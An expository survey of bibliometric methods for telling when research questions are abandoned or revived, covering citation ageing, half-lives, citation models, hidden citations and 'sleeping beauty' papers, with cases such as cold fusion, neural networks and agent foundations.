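# Bibliometric methods for detecting abandoned and revived research questions

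## What abandonment and revival mean for a research question

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many papers appear on a subject, who writes them, which earlier papers they cite and what words they use. Universities and funding agencies use it mainly to compare output and set priorities. Because the records include dates, a historian of science can also search them for the year when people stopped working on a research question and the year, if any, when they resumed. The hard part of this search is defining the research question.

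A research question is something that a group of researchers is trying to find out. Databases list papers rather than questions, so bibliometricians usually count topics, which are sets of documents that share words, tags or citations. They use the size of a topic to estimate activity on the question, which can be badly misleading, for example when a field changes its name. *Exploring Topics in Bibliometric Research Through Citation Networks and Semantic Analysis* (2021) traces an early name for bibliometrics, "statistical bibliography", to lectures that E. Wyndham Hulme gave in Cambridge in 1922. The word "bibliometrics" spread after a 1969 paper by Pritchard, and hardly anyone now uses the older name. A count of papers on "statistical bibliography" would therefore show a small field that died out, even though people never stopped asking what can be learned about science by counting publications.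 In March 2021, a search for "bibliometrics" and two related terms in the Web of Science, a large citation database, returned 20,268 records.

### Questions, topics and papers

Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2018), in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications*, define a topic as a problem area that contains a set of research questions and whose focus and vocabulary can shift over time. So one question inside a topic can lose all its researchers while the topic grows. How easily this is missed depends on how finely one divides the literature into classes. Sjögårde and Ahlgren grouped about 31 million papers by the citations between them, trying six settings for the size of the classes. They kept the setting that best matched the reference lists of some 35,000 long, review-like papers, reasoning that a review generally covers one topic. The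 neighbouring settings did almost as well, so there seems to be no sharply defined natural size for a topic.

How finely a map of science divides topics affects whether it can show that a question has been abandoned. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) compares a map of roughly 100,000 topics with one of 10,000. The key papers of a topic in the finer map concern a single narrow research problem, while those in the coarser map concern different but related problems. If researchers leave one of these related problems for another, the coarse topic's paper count does not change. But a very fine map can split one question in two when the people working on it change their methods, so that one question seems to have been abandoned and a new one started.

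A single paper is an even worse proxy for a research question. It may address several questions, and later authors may cite it for a dataset or technique rather than its question. It may also go uncited because a better paper on the same question replaced it. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems can name the early forerunners of research topics, lists research problems and methods separately. This separation is useful here too, since a method can fade while its problem stays open.

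### What a decline can mean

The number of papers published on a topic each year, or of citations to its main papers, may fall for some time because researchers have dropped the question, answered it, absorbed the answer into common knowledge, renamed the question, or moved to a venue that the database does not cover. The decline can look the same in all five cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

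A research question is abandoned when researchers stop working on it and leave it open. In *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, Ackermann (2006) took six signs of such "epidemics" from earlier work, including a rapid rise and fall in the numbers of authors and papers, and applied them to cold fusion and to polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the late 1960s. Such a spike shows that researchers left the topic, but later publications are needed to judge whether they left the question open. They probably did if nobody claims an answer, later surveys list the problem as unsolved or omit it, and the former authors now publish on something else. Polywater was not abandoned in this sense, because the literature collapsed after chemists answered the question by tracing the effect to impurities.

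When a question has been answered, later papers cite the result as settled and use it as a premise. The age of a topic's keywords doesn't show that such a result exists. *Mapping the Structure and Evolution of Software Testing Research* (2021) lists 66 keywords whose average publication date falls before June 2011. It suggests that random testing (running a program on randomly generated inputs) and testing based on written requirements may be in decline, but it does not call either topic dying or solved. That caution seems right. The paper also says that techniques that choose inputs with some guidance have partly replaced purely random ones, which looks like a change of method on a question that people are still working on.

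Sometimes an answer becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, a process known as obliteration by incorporation. Papers then cite the idea implicitly, naming it without a reference. In *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain tracked the phrase "Nash equilibrium", the name of a basic concept in game theory. In the most recent decade of the study, between 60% and 70% of each year's citations to the idea were implicit, so a count of formal citations would have missed more than half of its use.

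To detect a renamed question, one looks for papers under the new name that cite papers under the old one, ideally by some of the same people. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced evidence of nuclear fusion in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within months "cold fusion" was disreputable, but a small community kept working on it. Scientific American's *Cold Fusion Lives* gives the field's later name as low-energy nuclear reactions, and Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, add "condensed matter nuclear science", in use since 2002. A search for "cold fusion" would miss papers that use only the newer names. Zhou and colleagues guard against this problem by measuring whether an early line of work had grown by 2024 from the number of papers that cite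 its early papers, whatever words the new ones use. This method misses absorbed ideas, which people use without citing.

Searching a wider collection for the same authors, or for papers that cite them, will find work that has moved. Messinger and colleagues quote the physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that cold-fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals. A search limited to those journals would have found almost nothing, even though the field had just held its fourth international conference.

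A research question can also move to a neighbouring literature. Zhou and colleagues tracked contrastive pretraining, a way of training neural networks on unlabelled data, in a fixed collection of papers (a corpus) about convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. Its support grew from 1 paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's corpus. In 2024, only 7 of 664 papers cited its early work. Researchers were still using the technique, but they had moved it to transformers, a newer design outside the scope of the corpus.

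Calling a research question abandoned makes little sense without saying who abandoned it. Cold fusion, for example, fits three of the five descriptions at once. Most physicists dropped it, while a minority renamed it and took it to their own conferences.

### What a rise can mean

A revival is a lasting return of attention after a decline or after dormancy, a period of little or no attention. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units, are a well-documented case. In *La revanche des neurones*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on the rival symbolic approach, which works with explicit rules and representations. Neural networks came first, with early cybernetics. The symbolic approach took over from the early 1960s, and neural networks clearly led again only from the mid-1990s, returning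 under the name "deep learning". The search terms included both the old "perceptron" and the new "deep learning", because a search for the new term alone would have made the revival look like the start of a new field.

Cardon and colleagues also report some testimony that the new work continued the old. A researcher they interviewed recalled a 2012 conference at which Fei-Fei Li asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, whether the winning models differed fundamentally from those of the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. This is one person's memory of an answer from an advocate of neural networks, and it concerns the method more than any research question. It is still the right kind of evidence, because a revival requires later researchers to knowingly take up earlier researchers' work.

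A reused word can produce a rise in papers without any link to the earlier research. *Two Questions About the Origins of Connectionism* (2007) traces the use of "connectionism" for explaining the mind with neural networks back at least to a 1982 article. Psychologists had used the word much earlier for the view that learning consists of changes in the connections between stimuli and responses, or between neurons. Because the two senses are related, the confusion is harder to spot than with "epistemic AI", a label under which Zhou and colleagues found papers using "epistemic" in unrelated senses. Reading a sample of papers to see what the word means, and checking whether the later ones cite the earlier ones, will usually show whether the later papers revive the earlier question.

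Citations can also rise while nobody works on the question. Authors make ritual citations out of habit or courtesy, without taking up the cited paper's question, and readers can recognize these only from the sentence around the reference. Papers can also cite a study while discussing a different subject, as happened with Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism and which the journal later retracted. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020) identifies three topics that became more common among the citing papers after a first, partial retraction. Two of them concern retraction itself and use little medical vocabulary. Those citations are hardly ritual, but they are not evidence of renewed interest in the medical question.

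Finally, growth in the whole literature raises the count of papers on almost any topic. The usual correction is to use the topic's share, which is its documents in a year divided by all documents in the corpus that year. In the corpus that Zhou and colleagues assembled on federated reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning spread over many devices), the best candidate for a rising line of work had 6 papers out of 372 in 2023 and 9 out of 533 in 2024. Its count rose by half, but its share rose only from 1.6% to 1.7%. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two shares was 0.38 to 2.92. That range is compatible with either a steep fall in the share or a near-tripling.

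### Why a recent silence is never final

A study can show that nobody in its corpus published on a question between 2019 and 2026, but not that nobody will in any later year. The strongest defensible claim of abandonment is therefore that the corpus contains no sustained work on the question as of a given year. A revival that has already lasted, by contrast, can be examined. The symbolic approach to AI led for some three decades before neural networks overtook it, so an observer twenty years in would have had plenty of evidence for wrongly concluding that neural networks had been abandoned for good. Individual papers, too, sometimes find readers only after decades.

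How strongly a gap in publications suggests abandonment depends on the normal pace of the field. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) fits a model of growth and decay to physics topics and finds that they spread within a few years but take decades to decay, so three years without papers is weak evidence that a physics question has been abandoned. One could estimate the chance of revival from how often past gaps of the same length ended, but this assumes that the earlier fields resemble the present one, and the estimate may be too low because some of those gaps may still end.

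The newest data are also the least complete. When Sjögårde and Ahlgren extracted their records in March 2017, the Web of Science had not finished registering publications from 2016, so the latest years appeared to have fewer publications than they did. A revival may also lack a name at first, and *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) notes that existing methods can identify new topics only after researchers have explicitly labelled them.

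The date when a question was abandoned can be disputed. Goodstein held that mainstream physics rejected cold fusion on 1 May 1989, five weeks after it was announced. Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work in the field, point to a workshop that the US National Science Foundation co-sponsored that October. They also report a modest renaissance, with recent government funding in the United States and the European Union. The funding is evidence of renewed attention, but it does not establish whether the effect is real.

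### The records and what they leave out

Citation indexes record which papers cite which, so they make it possible to follow work even after its name changes. But a citation link doesn't show why a paper was cited, and some papers have no links at all. Of 33.1 million articles and reviews in the Web of Science, Sjögårde and Ahlgren had to exclude 2.4 million that had no citation link to any other paper in the set. Older work was affected most. About 123,000 of the excluded papers dated from 1980, compared with 37,000 from 2015. This is a problem for studying abandoned questions, because an isolated old paper may be exactly what a researcher is looking for.

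Titles and abstracts are easy to obtain in bulk. A Web of Science topic search covers only these and keywords, so it misses questions that authors raise only in the body of a paper. Abstracts also tend to describe what the authors achieved and omit what they gave up on. Tags, including author-chosen keywords, add a human judgement of what a document is about, but people apply them unevenly and their meaning can drift.

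Only a paper's full text shows why it cites another paper, or whether it uses an idea without citing a source. McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, examined 1,040 articles that use some form of the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategies", a term from evolutionary game theory. Judged by database records, the proportion that used the idea without crediting its source trended upward to a peak of 62% in 2002. When McCain read the citations in context, the percentages were lower and followed no clear pattern. Full text is harder to get, however, because many publishers restrict access. And no record includes the attempts that nobody wrote up, which may be most of the work on an abandoned question.

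### Agent foundations

Agent foundations raises nearly all of these difficulties together. It is theoretical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, decide and reflect on themselves. Its researchers ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and they hope the answers will help keep advanced AI systems in line with human intentions. Much of the work appears on the Alignment Forum, a curated web forum that opened in 2018 and that bibliographic databases cover poorly. Large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it) later became the leading form of AI, and much alignment research turned to studying and training them. Researchers may have dropped the older questions, or pursued them under other names in machine-learning papers, or the work may only have shrunk as a share of a much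 larger literature. The label is still in use. *Agent Foundations*, a tag page on the Forum's larger sister site LessWrong, lists posts from 2018 to February 2026, including an announcement of a 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University. Some tagged posts fall outside the field, such as one from January 2026 that recommends "agentic AI" for customer service.

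## How citations to published work normally fade

Yearly citations to a typical paper rise for a few years, peak and then fall, a pattern that bibliometricians call citation ageing. In most fields the peak comes two to seven years after publication, according to *Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015). In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) estimate that citations to nearly 90% of papers have already dropped sharply from their peak. Citations to papers on thriving questions also fall, so a fall suggests neglect only if it is earlier or steeper than usual.

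### Looking back and looking forward

Researchers usually measure how fast citations fade by their half-life, which has two definitions. The backward-looking half-life is the median age of the references in all papers published in a given year. The forward-looking half-life is the time it takes for yearly citations to the papers published in a given year to halve. Yin and Wang (2017) point out in *The Time Dimension of Science* that researchers pursued both approaches for decades without working out how they were related, which is one reason published results on ageing disagree.

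The term "half-life" comes from physics, where it means the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay. Burton and Kebler (1960) explored the analogy in *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures*, hoping to help librarians plan their collections. Later writers credited them with inventing the literature half-life, but Száva-Kováts (2002) disputes this in *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence*. Others had used the term earlier, and Burton and Kebler themselves argued that the two kinds of half-life differ in an essential way. According to *The 'Half-life' of Periodical Literature*, they were cautious because literature becomes obsolescent rather than disintegrating. Someone can always cite an old paper again. In 1961, Burton proposed "median age" instead, but the name didn't catch on.

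### How growth imitates forgetting

The backward-looking half-life mixes ageing with the growth of the literature. Suppose that citations to every paper halve every ten years, a decay rate of ln 2/10, or about 0.069 a year, and that the number of papers published grows continuously at 5% a year. Each paper of age a then receives fewer citations this year than a new one, by a factor of exp(−0.069a), and there are fewer papers of that age to cite, by a factor of exp(−0.05a). The two rates add up to 0.119, so this year's reference lists show a half-life of ln 2/0.119, or about 5.8 years.

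Growth alone shortens the half-life by more than four years. If papers never aged, growth of 5% would still give an apparent half-life of 13.9 years. If growth rose to 10% and stayed there, the half-life in reference lists would eventually fall from 5.8 to 4.1 years, even though each paper lost citations at the same rate as before. In a fast-growing field, a high share of recent papers in reference lists is therefore weak evidence that researchers have dropped older questions.

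Real data show the same effect. Of 17 studies in Yin and Wang's survey that fitted a curve to the ages of references, 12 chose an exponential or a variant of it. Yin and Wang think this is largely because the literature itself grows exponentially. In a 1965 analysis included in their survey, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the raw figures declined exponentially but were flat after allowing for the number of papers available to cite. References made in 1955 also show dips for works from around 1919 and 1942, because wars interrupted research rather than because interest in those years' questions later faded.

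When citations are tracked forward from a paper's publication, growth in the literature has the opposite effect and can look like a revival. Papers published in 1970 received 7.87% more citations in 2013 than in 2006, and Yin and Wang found similar late upturns for almost every year of publication they examined. By 2013 there were more papers, with longer reference lists, so even fading papers could be cited more often. To remove this effect, they divide a year's citations by the average number of new citations per existing paper in that year. For reference lists, they divide the number of references to each earlier year by the number of papers published in that year. After these corrections, both approaches give a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and falls slowly, with a long tail.

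Corrections of this kind have long been controversial. Brookes (1970), in *The Growth, Utility, and Obsolescence of Scientific Periodical Literature*, called an early proposal by Line questionable and impractical. There is also no single rate of ageing to recover. *The Aging of Scientific Literature* finds that archival journals age slowly, while those that support a research front (the current, fast-moving work in a field) age quickly. A ten-year-old paper with few recent citations might therefore be normal in one journal but unusually neglected in another.

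### A model of one paper's citations

A half-life gives only the speed of decline. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, model the whole citation history of a single paper. They assume that a paper gains citations at a rate that depends on three things: how many citations it already has, since well-known papers attract more; how far its novelty has faded, which follows a log-normal curve; and its "fitness", meaning how strongly the research community responds to it. Multiplying the three together and adding up the result over time gives the total number of citations a paper has received by age t:

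c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- m is the average number of references in a new paper. Wang, Song and Barabási set it to 30 throughout and report that the choice does not affect their results.
- λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers.
- μ, the "immediacy", governs how soon the citations arrive. A larger μ means a later peak.
- σ, the "longevity", governs how widely the citations spread out in time.
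- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Here it gives the fraction of the paper's ageing that is already over.
- The exponential comes from the advantage of being well cited, because early citations bring in later ones. Subtracting 1 makes the count start at zero.

For one physics paper, the estimates are λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. These values make sense if t is in days, in which case the formula gives about 96 citations after exp(μ) days (4.4 years) and about 363 after 20 years. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches m(exp(λ) − 1), or about 499. In the model, therefore, a paper's eventual total depends on its fitness alone, and μ and σ affect only the timing. In line with this, papers of similar fitness from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B* had different citation counts in their first years but had converged by year 20.

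Wang, Song and Barabási also tested the model's forecasts. They fitted it to the first five years of citations to *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s and predicted a range for each paper's total citations 30 years after publication. The true total fell inside the range for 93.5% of papers, but this percentage depends partly on how wide the ranges were, since a wider range is more likely to contain the true total.

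Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, replicated the analysis and found that for 14.75% of papers, the fit gave unreasonably large values, with μ above 5 and λ above 10, and enormous prediction errors. A λ of 10 implies more than 660,000 eventual citations. They found that using a paper's short-term citations to approximate its long-term total worked better. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact" (2014)* attributes the errors to overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits random variation in a short record. The reply proposes standard methods for keeping the parameters plausible, and reports that the model beats the simple approach with or without them.

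A later test suggests that the model works for ordinary papers but fails for those that matter most to a study of revival. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) tracked 50 years of citations to 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968, each with at least 10 citations in its first five years. They sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation histories and fitted the model to the first ten years. It predicted the totals well for the two classes whose citations came earliest, which made up 71.5% of the sample. For the class whose citations came latest, which made up 8%, the average error was about 40%. Papers in this class had received only 7% of their 50-year total after two years, yet about 60% of them ended up among the most cited tenth of the sample. Their early citation counts were much like those of other papers, so those counts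 could not be used to identify them.

Differentiating the formula gives the rate of new citations as λ(c + m) multiplied by the log-normal ageing curve, which eventually falls faster than c + m can grow. A large μ can delay the peak, but once a paper is older than exp(μ) and its yearly citations have started to fall, they cannot rise again under the formula, whatever the parameter values.

Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge this limit. They mention the "second acts" of older superconductivity papers, which gained citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, and the work of the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi on random networks, which became widely cited four decades after publication, when network science emerged. Both changes came from outside the papers' citation histories, and the formula has no term for such events. A smooth curve is useful as a baseline,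 since a large and lasting departure from it suggests that something happened. But its forecast that an old paper will remain little cited is an assumption of the model and shouldn't count as evidence that the question has been abandoned.

### Whether attention fades faster now

If citations now fade faster than they used to, a decline that once suggested abandonment may now be normal. *Long term variations in the aging of scientific literature* recalls an old expectation that literature would become obsolete sooner as science accelerated. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues tested this on articles and reviews published up to 2010 in clinical medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics, with 2.8 million to 10.8 million papers per field. They concentrated on the most cited tenth, whose yearly counts are large enough to analyse, and checked the results on papers between the 11th and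 30th percentiles. They divided each paper's yearly citations by the number in its peak year to compare the shapes of the declines.

For most papers, an exponential decline in citations towards a plateau fitted the data better than a power law, which has a longer tail. The typical decay rate rose over the decades in all four fields. The half-life, defined by the last year in which a paper still receives at least half its peak citations, also became shorter. But when time was measured by the number of papers published in the field since the peak, the half-life was roughly stable, with slight rises in medicine and biology. The study concludes that papers lose attention sooner because competing papers are published faster.

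This result depends on the definition of half-life. When they used the first year in which citations fell to half the peak, the half-life in years no longer shortened, and the half-life in papers published increased. Under the original definition, recent papers have had less time for a late burst of citations, which could account for some of the apparent shortening. In data that end in 2010, a paper that peaked in 1970 can have a half-life of up to 40 years, while one that peaked in 2000 can have at most 10.

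Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, found the opposite trend. They used cited half-life, the median age of the papers cited in each journal, for 13,455 journals between 1997 and 2013. The mean half-life was 6.5 years and grew by 0.13 years annually. Among journals with continuous data, it rose in 91% of subject categories, though it fell in engineering and chemistry. Both findings can be true, because a paper's citations can fall faster from a higher peak while reference lists as a whole reach further back, especially if the lists are getting longer. Neither study alone proves that scientists now forget faster or slower.

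A single half-life may also be the wrong description. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity (2020)*, which concerns physicists and inventors, divides attention into two parts. "Communicative memory" is the attention that comes from people talking about a recent work, and "cultural memory" is the attention that comes from its place in the written record. The first fades at rate p and passes into the second at rate r, and the second fades at rate q. If a work starts with one unit of attention, all of it communicative, the total after t years is

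S(t) = exp(−(p + r)t) + (r/(p + r − q))(exp(−qt) − exp(−(p + r)t))

With illustrative rates of p = 0.4, r = 0.1 and q = 0.05 a year, attention falls by 86% in the first ten years but by only 42% in the next ten. At the first year's rate of decline, about 2% would remain after ten years, rather than 14%. When this kind of curve is fitted to physics papers, the slower part takes over after roughly five to ten years. A steep early fall followed by a long, low tail is therefore normal. It does not mean that interest will disappear or, once the curve levels off, that it has revived.

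### Ideas too familiar to cite

A successful idea can look like a failure in citation counts when papers use it without citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton described this effect, called obliteration by incorporation, in 1968. For decades, researchers measured it by searching for one phrase at a time and checking whether the papers that used the phrase cited its source, as McCain did for "Nash equilibrium". Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) automated the search in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, using the full text of about a million papers.

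They gathered the passages in which papers cite earlier work, then used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that occur together, to link phrases in these passages to the cited papers. They kept a phrase only if it pointed to one topic at least 95% of the time. "Quantum discord", for instance, pointed to the same topic in 1,916 of 1,919 occurrences. They then looked for papers that used such a phrase without citing any of the papers that founded the topic, and called each case a hidden citation. The method found nine out of ten of the founding papers that specialists named for a sample of topics.

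Across 343 physics topics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every open one. The ratio varied widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the idea that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 hidden citations for every open one. Assigning a topic's hidden citations to individual papers is imprecise, and Meng and colleagues call these paper-level figures provisional. They found the same pattern in computer science, even for a recent topic such as deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error.

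The chance that a paper mentioning an idea also cites its source falls by about 20% over 20 years. It is also lower for ideas that papers mention more often (a correlation of −0.61), while the number of citations to the topic makes almost no difference. Even if the same number of papers mentioned an idea every year, its citations would therefore drop by about a fifth in two decades. Ordinary ageing has a much larger effect, since a ten-year half-life would remove three quarters of the citations in the same period. So obliteration, the loss of citations to ideas that papers still mention, probably does not explain most of the decline of a typical paper. It matters most for the few ideas that everyone in a field knows, and listing one of these as abandoned would be an especially embarrassing mistake.

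Much of the missing credit can be recovered by counting indirect citations. In most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work, often a review or textbook, that cited the founding paper. When these links are included, the chance that a paper credits the founding paper, directly or indirectly, rises with time instead of falling. Searching for the idea's name also helps, but only in full text. For 78.8% of the founding papers, the phrase that later identified the idea does not appear in the title or abstract, usually because other people coined it afterwards. Name searches also miss ideas that never got a distinctive name, and a question is less likely to have one than a theorem or a technique.

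### What a decay curve can show about a question

A decay curve describes how people use a paper, but a question can remain active after citations to every paper about it have faded. Physicists rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity, though they still work on the theory. The curve becomes informative when compared with those of papers from the same field and year with similar early citations, after correcting for growth. If a question's main papers all fade much faster than these peers, researchers may have abandoned the question, answered it or moved to a better formulation.

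When a paper receives few citations, a period with none may be due to chance. If a paper's citations peak at eight a year and then halve every ten years, it should receive about one a year thirty years after the peak. If citations arrive independently, there is then a 37% chance of none in the next year and about a 6% chance of none in the next three. Real citations tend to come in clusters, which makes gaps even more likely. In a small field, where most papers start with far fewer than eight citations a year, a single paper's citation record can hardly ever show that people have stopped caring about its question.

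Combining many papers on a topic reduces this noise, but recent declines remain hard to measure. *Trends in condensed matter physics* fits exponential declines to the share of physics papers on each of 28 topics. The average lifetime is about 25 years for topics that peaked before 1995 and about 10 years for those that peaked later. Physicists could now be dropping topics sooner, but the difference could also arise because only the beginning of the decline was visible for the later topics. If topics decline as papers do, quickly at first and then slowly, a fit to the first few years will underestimate their lifetimes. The study leaves open whether research trends are getting faster.

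## Papers recognised only after long neglect

Citations to a paper usually peak early and then decline over a long period. A small number of papers are hardly cited for years, sometimes for most of a century, and then cited heavily. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's 1865 paper on plant hybrids, which went largely unnoticed for 34 years. Bibliometricians have proposed several ways to identify such papers. Most of these methods detect work that was ignored from the start, rather than questions that researchers pursued, dropped and took up again.

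### Thresholds for neglect and recognition

Eugene Garfield, whose Science Citation Index grew into the Web of Science, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Garfield, 1990) defined it numerically as at most 10 citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index for 1945 to 1988 met this definition. One was Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on adrenaline receptors, which averaged 8 citations a year in its first decade and reached 134 in 1967.

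Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, examined the 450,000 articles in the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index and found 60 (1.3 per 10,000) that had few citations at first and many later. One was the first in-depth explanation of why gallium nitride, a semiconductor, gives off yellow light. It had two citations by 1992, but gained 20 to 30 a year from 1996. Glänzel and Garfield conclude that delayed recognition occurs but is rare, and that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

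The 2004 article describes the neglect as lasting five years, but its figure of 60 papers comes from a three-year test. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs had described the search in more detail a year earlier, in *Better late than never*. They first required at least 100 citations by 2000, which gave 77 papers with no more than one citation in their first three years and 29 with no more than two in their first five. They then changed the requirement to 50 citations and ten times the journal's average, which gave 60 and 16 papers respectively. The five-year figure of 16 is about 0.4 per 10,000.

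At least one of the 60 papers seemed neglected only because its citations were counted in the wrong database. This 1980 psychology paper, on judging how well a statistical model fits its data, had 13 citations by 1984 in the Science Citation Index. In the sister index for the social sciences, researchers had cited it frequently since 1981, and by 2000 it had more than 2,000 citations.

The fairy-tale vocabulary comes from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts attention. Three measurements define it, all of them leaving out authors' citations of their own work:

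- The length of sleep is the number of years of neglect, starting with publication. The study tried lengths from 5 to 10 years.
- The depth of sleep is the citation rate in those years. A "deep" sleep means at most one citation a year on average, and a "less deep" sleep means between one and two.
- The strength of awakening is the number of citations in the next four years, with a minimum of 21.

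Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 passed the test after ten years of deep sleep and another 311 after ten years of lighter sleep. From many such counts van Raan derived a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, N:

N ∝ s^(−2.7) · c_s^(2.5) · c_w^(−6.6)

In the formula, s is the length of sleep, c_s is the citation rate during sleep, and c_w is the strength of awakening. Doubling the length of sleep cuts the expected number of such papers to about 15% of its previous value, and doubling the strength of awakening cuts it to about 1%. The formula is a weak guide to papers that sleep for 50 years, because the data covered sleeps of only 5 to 10 years.

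In *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review*, Redner (2005) used the average time between a paper's publication and its citations, instead of a fixed period of neglect. Redner defined a "revived classic" as a research paper published before 1961, with more than 250 citations, for which this average was more than 70% of the paper's age. Only 12 of 353,268 papers in the *Physical Review* journals qualified. One was the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. These journals cited it 36 times before 1980 and 456 more times by mid-2003.

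Redner calls these cut-offs arbitrary, and the others are arbitrary too. Nearly 70% of the *Physical Review* articles had fewer than 10 citations in total. By that standard, Ahlquist's paper, with 8 citations a year, was a success from the beginning.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke and colleagues set out to score every paper without choosing any thresholds. Their beauty coefficient, B, compares a paper's citation history with a straight line drawn from its publication year to its highest peak. A sleeping beauty stays far below the line until shortly before the peak. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, and m is the year with the most citations, the line is

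ℓ(t) = c(0) + (c(m) − c(0)) · t/m

and the coefficient is

B = sum from t = 0 to m of (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

B adds up the gaps between the line and the actual citation count for each year up to the peak. Dividing each gap by c(t) shrinks it in years when the paper already had citations, and the max(1, …) avoids dividing by zero. B is zero if citations grow in a straight line or peak in the year of publication, and it can be negative if they run above the line.

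The awakening time is the year, up to the peak, in which the paper's citation count lies farthest from the line. The distance is

d(t) = |(c(m) − c(0))t − m·c(t) + m·c(0)| / √((c(m) − c(0))² + m²)

Suppose a paper's yearly citations, starting in year 0, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 10. The peak comes in year 9, so a straight line from the first count to the peak rises by 10/9, or about 1.11, citations a year.

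| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Line | 0 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 5.56 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 8.89 | 10 |
| Added to B | 0 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 5.56 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 3.44 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to B ≈ 33.6. The awakening time is year 7, when the distance from the line is greatest, at 70/√181 ≈ 5.2. The paper had no citations that year, so the formula dates the end of the sleep rather than the first sign of new interest.

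If a paper has no citations before its peak, the sum simplifies to B = c(m)(m − 1)/2. A paper that peaks at 10 citations after 41 years without any then scores 200, and so does one that peaks at 100 after 5 such years. A high B alone does not show that a paper went uncited for long, so one needs the awakening time as well.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for papers with at least one citation, covering 22,379,244 in the Web of Science and, separately, 384,649 in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). The highest score in the larger set, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, with an awakening in 2002. Six of Redner's 12 revived classics are in the top ten of the physics set, and the other six rank between 45th and 218th, all within the top 0.1%. The two methods agree well, though both favour papers whose citations come mostly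 at the end.

The date of an awakening also depends on the database. The awakening of the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper dates to 1987 in the APS data, which include only citations from APS journals, and to 1994 in the Web of Science.

### Popular, dropped and taken up again

B ignores citations after a paper's highest peak, so it can miss papers that were popular, then neglected, then revived, which are the ones that matter most when studying revived questions. For example, a paper with yearly citations of 0, 6, 10, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9 fits this pattern. Its highest peak is in year 2, and the line from year 0 to that peak passes through 5 in year 1, when the paper had 6 citations. B is therefore (5 − 6)/6, or about −0.2, and the later fall and recovery don't affect it.

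If the last count is 11 instead of 9, the highest peak moves to year 9, so B covers the whole history and rises to about 24.2. If the last count is 10, the two peaks tie, and B is −0.2 or 21.5 depending on which peak one uses.

The awakening time has a similar fault, because the distance formula ignores whether a point is above or below the line. With a final count of 11, the line is equally far from year 2, when the paper's first popularity peaked, and year 7, near the end of its neglect.

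Most of the threshold definitions would miss this paper too. Glänzel and van Raan each searched only for papers neglected straight after publication. Redner's test requires an average citation age above 70% of the paper's own age, and the figure is about 52% for this paper and 92% for the paper in the table. A paper of this kind could pass Garfield's test, which uses only ages 10 and 20, if its second peak were high enough.

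The 1957 paper that gave the standard theory of superconductivity is among the most cited in the *Physical Review* journals, and Redner notes that its citations closely follow activity in the field. They fell to their lowest point in 1985, the year before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors. Although the paper is not one of the 12 revived classics, its citation history is better evidence of how interest in a research question rises and falls than most of theirs are.

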